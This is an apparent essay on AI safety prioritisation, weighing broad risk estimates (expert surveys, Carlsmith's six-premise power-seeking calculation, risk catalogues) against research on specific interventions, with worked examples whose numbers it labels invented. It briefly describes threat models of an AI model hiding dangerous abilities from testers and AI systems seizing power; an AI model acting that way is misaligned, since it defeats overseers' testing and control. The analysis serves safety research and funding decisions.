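# Studying particular AI interventions or assessing AI risk broadly: which research better informs safety priorities

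## Two kinds of research and the decisions they serve

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence through technical research, law and the policies of AI companies. Its funders and researchers have more possible projects than money or people, and two kinds of research can help them choose. Broad risk assessment lists, describes or estimates the dangers of AI without evaluating any particular action against them, as in a survey that asks AI researchers how likely human extinction is. Intervention research estimates what a particular action would change. There is an argument that the field should do less risk assessment and more intervention research. It has no canonical statement, since different writers defend different parts of it, and its strength depends heavily on which decision the research is for.

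### A funder with two applicants

A funder might have three million dollars and two applicants. One wants to campaign for a law requiring outside audits of AI developers' safety practices. The other wants to build a method for detecting when an AI model hides its capabilities from testers.

The funder and the technical project are made up, but the campaign has a real counterpart. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called AVERI in January 2026 to push for external audits of the most capable models, as Fortune reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI has raised $7.5 million, according to The Decoder, so a grant of a few million dollars is realistic. Campaigners also still have work to do, since Illinois is the only one of three US states with similar laws to require annual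 independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Suppose the funder starts with a risk estimate from a survey in which experts give, on average, a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe this century. (This number is invented, like the others in this example.) The funder learns from this that the stakes are high, and perhaps that AI deserves money that would otherwise have gone to malaria nets. The funder doesn't learn which applicant to pick, because the estimate is the same whoever gets the grant.

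An intervention study starts from the grants. For the campaign, the researcher would ask how likely an audit law is anyway, how much the campaign would raise that chance, whether auditors would find real problems, and what developers would do about them. For the technical project the questions are whether the method would work, whether somebody else would build it a year later, and whether developers would use it. The answers might boil down to this:

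| | Audit campaign | Technical project |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the funder makes neither grant | 10% | 10% |
| Share of that risk removed if the applicant succeeds | 1% | 0.5% |
| Rise in the chance of success because of the grant | 2 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Expected reduction in risk | 0.2 basis points | 0.25 basis points |

A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, and the last row is the product of the other three. The technical project comes out slightly ahead. It would still be ahead if the risk were 5% or 20%, since the same figure multiplies both columns. But if the campaign raised the chance of a law by 3 points instead of 2, the campaign would come out ahead. So for this choice the funder should care much more about the second and third rows than about the first, but the second and third are the hard ones to fill in.

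### The terms in that calculation

The 10% here is the chance of an existential catastrophe. An existential risk from AI is a danger that AI will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, for example if AI systems that nobody can switch off take control for good. People in the field also often use the broader term "catastrophic risk", which covers harm on a huge scale whether or not humanity could recover, such as a virus designed by terrorists with an AI model's help that kills ten million people. A law could greatly reduce the risk of such a virus but do very little to prevent a takeover, so researchers studying the law's effect have to specify which outcome they are counting.

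An intervention is a specific action that someone could take or fund to change how AI turns out, such as giving three million dollars to a particular audit campaign. Making AI safer is an aim rather than an intervention, because it doesn't specify an action.

The baseline risk is the probability of the bad outcome without the intervention, which is the 10% in the first row. It should include the effects of what other people will do anyway. If Congress was going to pass an audit law regardless, the benefit of that law belongs in the baseline. What would have happened without the intervention is called the counterfactual, and it can remove the case for a grant. A campaign for a good law has changed nothing if the law would have passed in the same form and the same year without it.

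The marginal effect is the change that the next unit of money or work makes, as opposed to the average effect of all of it. The first million dollars might pay a campaign's lawyers to draft a workable bill, while the tenth million pays for more advertisements. Davis makes this point about charity in general in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*. The impact of the next dollar depends on how much funding an intervention already has, and a model of average cost-effectiveness leaves that out.

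A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm would come about. For example, an AI model learns to recognise tests, hides a dangerous ability during them, and uses it after release. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which someone expects an intervention to produce its result. For instance, a campaign gets a law passed, an auditor gets access to the model and finds the hidden ability, and the developer delays the release.

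Some step in the theory of change must block some step in the threat model, and this doesn't happen automatically. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* defines auditing to include both evaluating developers' systems and verifying their claims. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois auditor's job as assessing whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's Act. An auditor who only assesses compliance might never test the model for hidden abilities.

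Prioritisation research is meant to help people decide which problems or actions deserve the next unit of money or work. Examples include a report ranking the funder's two applicants and one ranking AI against malaria. It can draw on risk assessments, intervention studies or both. Macrostrategy is research on the largest questions about the long-term future and how to influence it. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of how a period of explosive AI progress might play out, and describes the work as usually several steps away from anything actionable.

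### From clarifying problems to prescribing answers

The literature doesn't divide neatly into these two kinds of research. In *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas sorts research on governing advanced AI into three lines of work.

- Problem-clarifying work aims to understand the challenge. Much of it concerns what Maas calls strategic parameters: features of the world (how soon advanced AI will arrive, who will build it, what rules already apply) that determine which interventions are appropriate or viable. Threat models and surveys of how researchers rate different risk scenarios belong here.
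- Option-identifying work maps who could act and how: the key actors, the levers each of them could use, and the ways other people might get them to use those levers. Auditing schemes appear in this part.
- Prescriptive work recommends something. It includes theories of change, rules of thumb for good regulation, and concrete proposals such as licensing regimes or a pause in development.

In the funder's case, a problem-clarifying study might explain how a model comes to hide its abilities. An option-identifying study might list the parties that could demand an audit, such as a legislature, an insurer or a large customer. A prescriptive paper might argue for a federal law.

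Prescriptive work is not necessarily the intervention research the funder needs, because someone can recommend an audit law, or even draft it, without estimating what it would change. Maas presents the proposals in the review without comparing or ranking them. Some of the work that does examine how well actions perform is in the problem-clarifying part, including assessments of different approaches to alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) divides technical work in a way that fits the funder's question better. According to the paper, such work can identify areas where intervention is needed, assess the efficacy of potential governance actions, or enhance the options, for instance by designing ways to enforce a rule. The second of these, assessing efficacy, is effectively intervention research.

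Maas also remarks that there had been more organised literature on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. This is limited evidence that the field leans towards problems, because it is one reviewer's impression from 2023, it concerns proposals more than evaluations, and Maas guesses that the review captures at best about 70% of the relevant work.

The two kinds of research are better seen as ends of a range, from estimates of danger to estimates of what a single grant would change. Several familiar kinds of work fall in between.

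A test of a model's dangerous capabilities, such as whether it can walk a novice through making a pathogen, looks like risk assessment, and Maas lists the analysis of dangerous capabilities among the threat models. Maas also reasonably lists model evaluations among the levers that developers can use. If a developer has promised to hold back any model that crosses a certain threshold, the test result triggers an action. But the testers don't measure how much safer the world becomes when the developer keeps that promise (for example, a rival might release an equally capable model a month later). So the test belongs somewhat closer to risk assessment than to the study of interventions.

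Threat modelling is a little closer to the study of particular interventions than broad risk assessment is. Stein-Perlman (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes threat modelling's goal as understanding one or more risks deeply to inform interventions. A good causal model of a threat helps people find where they could intervene and what conditions they would have to meet to avert it. Researchers can use those conditions to derive intermediate goals that are more specific and actionable than "make AI go better". But this doesn't show that any available action would meet the conditions.

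Histories of how earlier attempts at governance turned out are closer to the intervention end. Maas's review covers nuclear non-proliferation, for example. Of 74 states that decided to build or use nuclear reactors, observers have at some time considered 69 potentially able to pursue nuclear weapons, but only 10 acquired them, and another 7 started programmes and gave them up. This is evidence about the results of real interventions, which no survey of AI risk contains, but it does not give an effect size. Maas credits a mix of norms, treaties, export controls, American pressure and domestic politics for the restraint. To estimate how much the treaties alone contributed, a historian would need to know how many of those states would have built weapons without them.

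### Three decisions

Where a study falls on this range says something about its use, but its use also depends on who is deciding what. Research can inform at least three decisions about AI safety:

1. how much to spend on AI safety compared with other problems;
2. which AI risk to work on;
3. which action to take against a given risk.

The overall level of risk matters most for deciding how much to spend on AI safety. If the risk were 1% rather than the funder's 10%, both grants in the table would lose nine tenths of their expected value, while a malaria charity's would stay the same. Davis says people often settle such comparisons by intuition, theoretical arguments or a "vibes-based allocation". Rethink Priorities, the research organisation behind Davis's series, wants to replace some of that with explicit models. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* gives the example of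 a donor checking how much the recommended split changes if they value animal welfare twice as much.

*Doing Prioritization Better* (2025), a post about how the effective altruism movement sets its priorities, gives a fairly good argument for broad assessment at this level. It tentatively suggests that roughly estimating how much the world would gain from preventing a danger is often easier than knowing how much a particular intervention would contribute. It also warns that AI safety could score as hugely important and still lack projects that are ready for funding, or experienced organisations to run them. So even this decision requires a rough idea of what the money would buy, as well as the size of the problem.

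*Which AI risk to work on.* A funder already committed to AI might be choosing between engineered pandemics, loss of control over AI systems, and coups carried out with AI. The funder needs to know how much each threat contributes to the total risk, not just the total. Stein-Perlman distinguishes modelling one threat from the related task of assessing all the threats in a class to prioritise among them, and this choice requires the second. It also requires a list that includes the right threats. 80,000 Hours credits macrostrategy with part of the field's expansion beyond its original focus on misalignment, including into work on AI-enabled pandemics. This is a point in favour of research that seems remote from any grant.

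Choosing among AI risks falls awkwardly between choosing a cause and choosing an intervention. In the comments on *Doing Prioritization Better*, a reader objected that the two categories overlap: someone who ranks AI welfare against AI-enabled coups is comparing causes if causes are defined narrowly, but working within a single cause if they are defined broadly. One author agreed with much of this, but replied that the work still changes with the breadth of the subject. Nobody can do a meaningful cost-effectiveness analysis of "animals", the author argued, but they can do one of a particular animal intervention. The same seems true of "loss of control". A funder can reduce it only through particular actions, so a ranking of AI risks implicitly depends on a guess about the best action against each.

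When a funder chooses among actions against a given risk, the baseline risk is the same for all of them, so the funder needs to know how much of it each action would remove. The argument for intervention research is strongest for this decision.

The funder's own choice is a decision of this last sort only if both grants bear on the same threat. Suppose audits would mostly prevent thieves from stealing and misusing models, while the technical project would mostly prevent loss of control. Then the table's first row is wrong. If misuse accounts for 2 of the 10 percentage points and loss of control for 8, each grant can remove only a share of its own portion. A mistake about the total would not change the ranking if the proportions stayed the same, but a mistake about the split could reverse it, so the funder would need a risk assessment.

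## What broad risk assessments measure

A funder who needs to know how much of the total risk comes from misuse and how much from loss of control could consult four kinds of source: surveys that ask experts for probabilities, catalogues of risks, reports that summarise the scientific evidence, and calculations that break a catastrophe into steps. Catalogues and summary reports usually give no overall probability. Surveys and calculations do, but it's often unclear what assumptions about safety work the probability is based on.

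### Expert surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and its results are probably the most quoted in the field. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, the group emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. It received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

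The best-known question is how likely progress in AI is to lead to human extinction, or to a loss of human power that is about as lasting and serious. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 round they were 5% and 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reproduces that round's wording. The doubling of the median is weak evidence of a large change in opinion, because the mean hardly moved. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Answers varied widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or lower and another quarter at 25% or higher.

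AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each respondent sees one of three similar versions of the extinction question at random, and that one version covers only the next hundred years. Pooling all three gives a mean of 18.2%, almost the same as the general version alone. Wording mattered more elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave 2042 when asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans, but 2098 when asked when every occupation could be automated. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the two dates are 56 years apart. AI Impacts also warns that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it sampled.

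The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to elicit and score predictions, pays more attention to who is forecasting. In late 2022 it ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on other questions) tried to persuade each other. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) cites these figures to argue against this kind of forecasting.

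The institute now also runs a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), that surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public each month. Many of the questions will have clear answers within a few years. In the spring 2026 round, for instance, the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

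The panel's forecasters also gave a probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. Their answers aren't comparable to AI Impacts' 10% because the two questions cover different outcomes. The panel's question would count a plague caused by AI that killed a billion people, which AI Impacts' would not, but it would leave out a bloodless, permanent takeover that AI Impacts' would include.

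Some of the panel's numbers aren't probabilities of events. For example, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress, and the average answer was 23%. A comment under *Introducing LEAP* recounts that the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the difference.

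Surveys like these can help a funder decide how much to spend on AI safety compared with other problems. They're a rough guide, but a median of 10% or even 0.38% is a reason to take the problem seriously. They help much less with choosing among AI risks, because the main question doesn't mention a cause. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in an earlier AI Impacts survey and regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey dwelt on extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She seems right, but a funder choosing between biosecurity and loss of control needs to know the mechanism.

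*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports an August 2020 survey about mechanisms, which was sent to 135 AI safety and governance researchers and answered by 75. Respondents were told to suppose that an existential catastrophe from AI had happened, and estimated how likely it was to have come about through each of five scenarios, such as deliberate misuse or a war that AI helped to bring about. The median estimates were between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario and 20% for anything else, but individual answers varied greatly. The similar medians are a weak reason to spread money evenly across the scenarios, because the researchers disagreed about which scenario was most likely rather than agreeing that all five were equally likely.

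The survey's definition of a catastrophe included humanity falling permanently and drastically short of its potential because it used AI badly. One reader objected that this combines using AI too much with using it too little. The reader argued that because these problems have opposite remedies, knowing the probability of such a catastrophe doesn't help anyone decide what to do. One author accepted this, and said the survey was meant to find out what respondents thought would have gone wrong if a catastrophe happened, not what they thought of interventions, which a separate survey could cover.

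However, Clarke and colleagues did ask for the probability of catastrophe if people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality put no further money or work into AI safety and governance. Comparing this answer with the respondents' estimate without that condition gives a rough measure of the combined effect of those contributions. A funder would still need to know how much the next grant would add. Most surveys don't include such a question, and respondents have to guess how much safety work to assume.

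*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This preference doesn't include an estimate of how much risk a slowdown would remove.

### Catalogues and synthesis reports

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of AI risks. Peter Slattery and colleagues built it by searching the literature for existing classifications, copying out each risk they listed, and coding it by cause and domain. The cause code records whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The domain code assigns the risk to one of seven domains, such as misinformation or malicious actors, and to a subdomain. The first version, from 2024, had 777 risks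 from 43 classifications. By the end of 2025, the database had more than 1,700 risks from 74 classifications.

A funder deciding which AI risk to work on can use the repository to check a list of threats for obvious gaps. But the number of entries on a risk reflects how often people write about it, not how likely or severe it is, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that many entries overlap. The repository may also be incomplete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning that risk taxonomies can give a false sense of completeness.

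*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) estimates how likely each risk is to lead to catastrophe, which a catalogue of risks does not. It reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing the group's. They rated each risk twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations". Under business as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralised power.

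This is closer to intervention research than any of the surveys above. A funder could plausibly use it to prioritise the five risks that ordinary precautions wouldn't fix, or the precautions themselves. Still, the drop from 18 to five is hard to interpret, because a risk that fell from 11% to 9% leaves the list while one that fell from 60% to 11% stays on it. The mitigations are also bundled, so the count doesn't show which of them reduced the risks. "Catastrophic" here includes financial losses above $100 billion, a far lower threshold than human extinction.

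A synthesis report is like a very long literature review. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international bodies. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses (misuse, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as job losses), and how people are trying to manage those risks.

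The report helps funders choose among AI risks mainly by separating threats backed by real evidence from threats that are still mostly theoretical. For example, it shows that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks, while experts disagree about loss of control. It also reviews safeguards, which helps somewhat with choosing an action. But it doesn't calculate a total risk and, by design, doesn't recommend policies. It also doesn't rank safeguards by how much risk each would remove, which would be difficult given how little evidence there is on their real-world effect.

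### Multiplying conditional probabilities

In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems that can plan, act in the world and understand their strategic position seek power that nobody meant them to have. He split this scenario into six premises and gave each a probability of holding by 2070, assuming that all the previous ones hold. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises hold.

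| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power | 40% | 5.4% |
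| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A calculation like this helps with all three decisions, but not equally. A funder can use the 5.1% to compare AI with other problems. Because the estimate covers one particular threat, the funder could also compare it with a similar estimate for engineered pandemics, if somebody made one. The premises show which probabilities an action would have to lower. If technical research lowered the third premise from 40% to 30%, the total would fall by a quarter, to about 3.9%.

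The calculation gives no reason to think that a particular research project would lower the probability of the third premise from 40% to 30%, or even to 39.9%. An action might also affect several premises at once. Outside audits, for example, could make developers less likely to deploy an unsafe system and give governments the warning they need to contain one. Anyone evaluating audits would have to include both effects in the calculation.

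In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He did not give new numbers for the premises, which would have been the most useful part for a funder. Raising the first premise, that such systems would be feasible by 2070, from 65% to 100% would only have brought the total to 7.9%, so he must have become more pessimistic about something else as well. Technical research might look more urgent if he had come to think that safe systems were harder to build, but the money might do more good elsewhere if he had become less confident in society's ability to contain the damage.

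### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

All of these probabilities are judgements, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore them. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a forecaster can provide a justification in only three ways.

Inductive risk estimates rely on similar past cases, called a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers. Human extinction from AI has no good reference class. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that choosing a reference class always takes some intuition,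 but AI is much further from any precedent than car accidents are, or even the collapse of the Soviet Union.

With a trustworthy model of how something works, a forecaster can deduce the probability of an event that has never happened. Astronomers can do this for asteroids. They extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and data from nuclear weapons tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and governance, and nobody has an equivalent model of either. In Carlsmith's calculation, only the multiplication is deductive, because he had to judge each of the six inputs.

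*Subjective judgement* is the remaining method, and forecasters who rely on it disagree widely. In the 2022 tournament, the upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates (12%) was at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters', and months of argument changed few minds. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that comparing track records, which could normally settle such a dispute, does not work for rare events.

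They imagine two forecasters answering different sets of questions. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. The second forecaster is wrong only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%, and even there loses very little in expected score. If ε is the 1% floor, the average loss per question under the logarithmic scoring rule is around ε², or 0.0001. Luck makes the scores vary by far more than that, so telling the two forecasters apart would take around 1/ε⁴ questions, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion.

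Those numbers depend on the forecasters answering different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule. But hardly anyone answers that many, so a good record on elections is still very weak evidence about whether somebody's 1% for extinction should be 0.001%.

Forecasters reply that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but vaguer ones. Calling a risk "negligible" is a prediction too, and people interpret such words very differently. Forecasters also argue that people can usefully forecast many serious dangers that lack a reference class. In December 2021, for example, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, when some commentators still insisted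 there would be no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. Forecasters add that people who repeatedly predict AI progress correctly probably understand it better, and that much of the value of forecasting comes from identifying the warning signs that precede a catastrophe.

The Ukraine example is good evidence that unique events can be forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have no objection in principle to assigning probabilities to such events, and they welcome forecasts of AI milestones. The disagreement is mostly about whether skill at predicting next year's AI models carries over to predicting extinction, and nobody has good evidence either way. One of the essay's readers also pointed out that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a prediction about an intervention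 with no reference class.

Early in their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to using the probabilities in public policy but concede that they may help companies and other private decision makers. A foundation giving away its own money doesn't owe the public the justification that a government does when it bans something. It would still face estimates that vary by a factor of 100, though whether a better estimate would change its decision is a separate question.

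### How safeguards enter a risk model

Another reader of the essay objected that it's unclear how much human effort a probability of doom already includes, a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. Policymakers need to know what an intervention would cause. For asteroids, the natural baseline is the risk if nobody tries to deflect one, and climate scientists can separate business as usual from mitigation reasonably well. AI has no clean "no mitigation" case, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that people will buy. A funder can still work from a baseline that already counts other people's efforts, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities of AI doom are entirely useless. But forecasters would have to say that this is what they are estimating, and most of them don't.

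Risk modelling is meant to make such assumptions explicit. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, describe two main approaches, both developed largely for cyberattacks. In the first, researchers choose representative scenarios, break each into steps, and use historical data to estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how much AI would raise the frequency of attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. The second uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables linked into it. Safeguards can be variables in the network, so a researcher can in principle switch one on and see how the estimated risk changes.

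Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker with an AI model's help has a 50% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A filter that halves the chance of success at one step halves the overall chance, to about 1.6%. (These numbers are invented.) The 2026 papers give several reasons to distrust this kind of estimate, though it seems to be what the funder wants.

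The steps probably aren't independent. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. In the extreme case, an attacker who can do one step can do them all, and the attack succeeds 50% of the time rather than 3%. A filter that blocks half of these attackers still halves the risk, but it now removes 25 percentage points instead of 1.6. Jackson and colleagues say most current models still assume independence, partly because correlations are so demanding to estimate. Five parameters have 10 pairwise correlations, and ten have 45.

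Most models also represent one attack against one assumed set of defences that doesn't change. But attackers who are blocked by one company's filter might switch to another company's model, which raises their chance of success at that step again. Defenders adapt too, so a model can overestimate or underestimate the risk. Researchers could include these responses, but they would have to estimate many more numbers, and a standard Bayesian network can't represent feedback loops without extensions.

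The assessment also needs a number for the filter's effect. Risk management standards require an organisation to consider how well its safeguards work in operation, including how they might fail. Engineers in older industries know how their safeguards perform from long experience. For advanced AI, Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence "severely limited", since many safeguards are recent and some have no sustained record of use. Their example is unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. It suppresses the knowledge in most situations, but a determined user can often bring it back with clever prompts or a little further training. The filter could likewise halve the risk from casual users but barely reduce the risk from determined ones, who matter most.

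According to the same paper, researchers have not yet agreed on how to characterise a safeguard's effectiveness. Trials could partly answer this question. Some developers already run uplift studies, which measure how much better novices do at a task such as hacking when they can use an AI model. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual parts of a risk model against results like these, since nobody can test the whole model against catastrophes that haven't happened.

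They also argue against using a single model for every question. A regulator deciding whether an AI system is too dangerous to release needs a cautious upper bound on the risk. A funder choosing between safeguards needs a model of how each one interrupts the harm, but can tolerate large errors in the estimate of total harm. Two models might give different estimates of the annual damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks and still both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another.

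## When a better risk estimate changes a decision

The argument for intervention research assumes that a funder can often pick the better safeguard without knowing the total risk. Pieced together from the writers who defend parts of it, the argument has four premises:

1. Prioritisation research is worth what it changes in decisions.
2. Decisions turn on how much an action reduces risk per dollar.
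3. Within the range of estimates that informed people hold, the level of risk seldom changes the order of the options.
4. The effects of interventions are more uncertain than the level of risk, and research can reduce that uncertainty.

The first two premises need only minor corrections. The claim about the order of the options is true for only some decisions. The problem with the last premise is that nobody has shown how far research can reduce the uncertainty.

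### What a dollar buys

To work out how much an action reduces risk per dollar, a funder needs four quantities:

benefit per dollar = baseline risk × relative risk reduction × value at stake ÷ cost

The relative risk reduction is the share of the baseline risk that the action removes. The value at stake is how much the catastrophe would destroy, in lives or any other unit. The technical project that the funder considered earlier would remove 0.5% of the risk if it worked, and the grant makes success 5 percentage points more likely, so the expected relative reduction is 0.025%. With a baseline risk of 10%, eight billion lives at stake and a cost of $3 million, the formula gives one life saved for every $15. All of these inputs except the population are invented, so the result isn't evidence that AI safety work is cost-effective.

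If two actions target the same risk, the baseline risk and the value at stake cancel when the funder compares them:

benefit of A ÷ benefit of B = (relative reduction by A ÷ cost of A) ÷ (relative reduction by B ÷ cost of B)

This is why the size of the risk didn't affect the ranking of the funder's two applicants. But if A targets engineered pandemics and B targets loss of control, they have separate baseline risks, which don't cancel. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, removing 1% of a 20% risk does twenty times as much good as removing 1% of a 1% risk.

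Even for a single risk, the cancellation assumes that an action removes the same share of the risk whether it is high or low, which isn't always true. If the risk is 90% because nobody has any idea how to control advanced AI, a slightly better way of testing models might remove almost none of it, while the same method could remove a fair share of a 10% risk. In such cases, someone who learns the baseline risk also learns something about how well the intervention works.

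### What information is worth

*Value of information*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as the extent to which additional information improves a decision. This value depends on how likely the information is to change the decision and how much better the new choice would be.

Suppose a funder is choosing between two actions that cost the same and target the same risk. Action A removes 1% of the risk. Action B removes either 0.2% or 5%, and the funder thinks these are equally likely. Without more research, the funder should pick B, which removes 2.6% on average. If a study could reveal B's true effect first, the funder would pick B if it removed 5% and A if B removed only 0.2%. This would remove 3.0% on average (half of 5% plus half of 1%). The study is worth the difference, 0.4% of the baseline risk, or 4 basis points if that risk is 10%. A study that revealed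 the baseline risk would be worth nothing to this funder, who would pick B whatever the result.

Now suppose each action removes exactly 1% of the risk it targets, but the risks differ in size. The first risk is either 1% or 20%, with equal chances, and the second is 3%. The first risk averages 10.5%, so a funder who has to choose now should work on it, for an expected reduction of 0.105 percentage points. A funder who could learn the first risk beforehand would switch to the second whenever the first turned out to be 1%. This raises the expected reduction to 0.115 points (half of 0.20 plus half of 0.03). The risk assessment helps here, but research on the interventions would add nothing, because the funder already knows what share of its target each one removes.

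The risk assessment is useful only because 3% lies between the two possible values. If those values were 4% and 20%, the funder would work on the first risk either way.

*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) shows how to turn gains like these into a budget for research on global catastrophic risk (GCR). Research is worth buying as long as the expected risk reduction per dollar, counting the cost of the research, is higher than it would be without the research. If each action in these examples costs $10 million, the funder should pay up to about $1.5 million to learn B's effect in the first example, and up to about $950,000 to learn the first risk in the second. The numbers in the examples are invented, and different ones could easily make the second sum larger than the first.

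Judging research by the decisions it changes makes sense if everyone's decisions count, not just the funder's. The best objection is that risk estimates also help people see whether the field is making progress and persuade them to take the problem seriously. But persuasion can change decisions too, as when a machine-learning researcher reads that colleagues put the risk at 10% and then changes jobs. If such decisions count, broad assessments look more useful than they do to a funder who is already convinced, although a newcomer probably doesn't care whether the estimate is 8% or 12%.

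### The case against precise estimates of P(doom)

P(doom) is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The most direct defence of the claim that its level seldom matters is harsimony's LessWrong post *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*. The post argues that even a 1% chance of catastrophe this century would make AI the largest existential risk, since nuclear war, pandemics and the rest each seem to pose less than that, so it doesn't matter much where the true figure lies between 1% and 99%. It also argues that people working on AI safety should try as many things as possible, and quickly, whatever the figure. Readers are challenged to name a project they would fund if the risk were 90–99% but not if it were 1–10%, or the reverse.

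A commenter, Dagon, replied that precision beyond an order of magnitude probably doesn't matter, but that people don't agree on the order of magnitude. The surveys support the second point. A quarter of the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts put the risk at 1% or lower, and the superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament was 0.38%. Dagon added that the most important risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, because a funder has to multiply the size of the risk by how much its money can change it. harsimony agreed, and didn't know of any attempts to estimate how much different projects could reduce P(doom).

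Depending on the other numbers in that multiplication, the level of risk can matter a lot or hardly at all. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* puts the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's recommended charities at about $5,000. The funder's technical project, at $15 a life, would save lives for less than those charities as long as the baseline risk was above 0.03%. Even the superforecasters' median is far above that, so a better estimate of the risk would not help with the comparison. But if the project removes only a hundredth of the share of risk that the funder guessed, the break-even risk rises to 3%, and informed people's estimates fall both above and below that.

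In another reply, harsimony claimed that cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% would both make the future ten times as valuable in expectation. Only the second cut does, by raising the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, a gain of only a tenth. Still, the two cuts are equally valuable, because each adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival. The reply therefore works, and the starting risk doesn't matter, if a given project would remove the same number of percentage points at any level of risk. If a project removes a fixed share of the risk, as in the formula above, it does nearly ten times as much good when the risk is 99% as when it is 10%.

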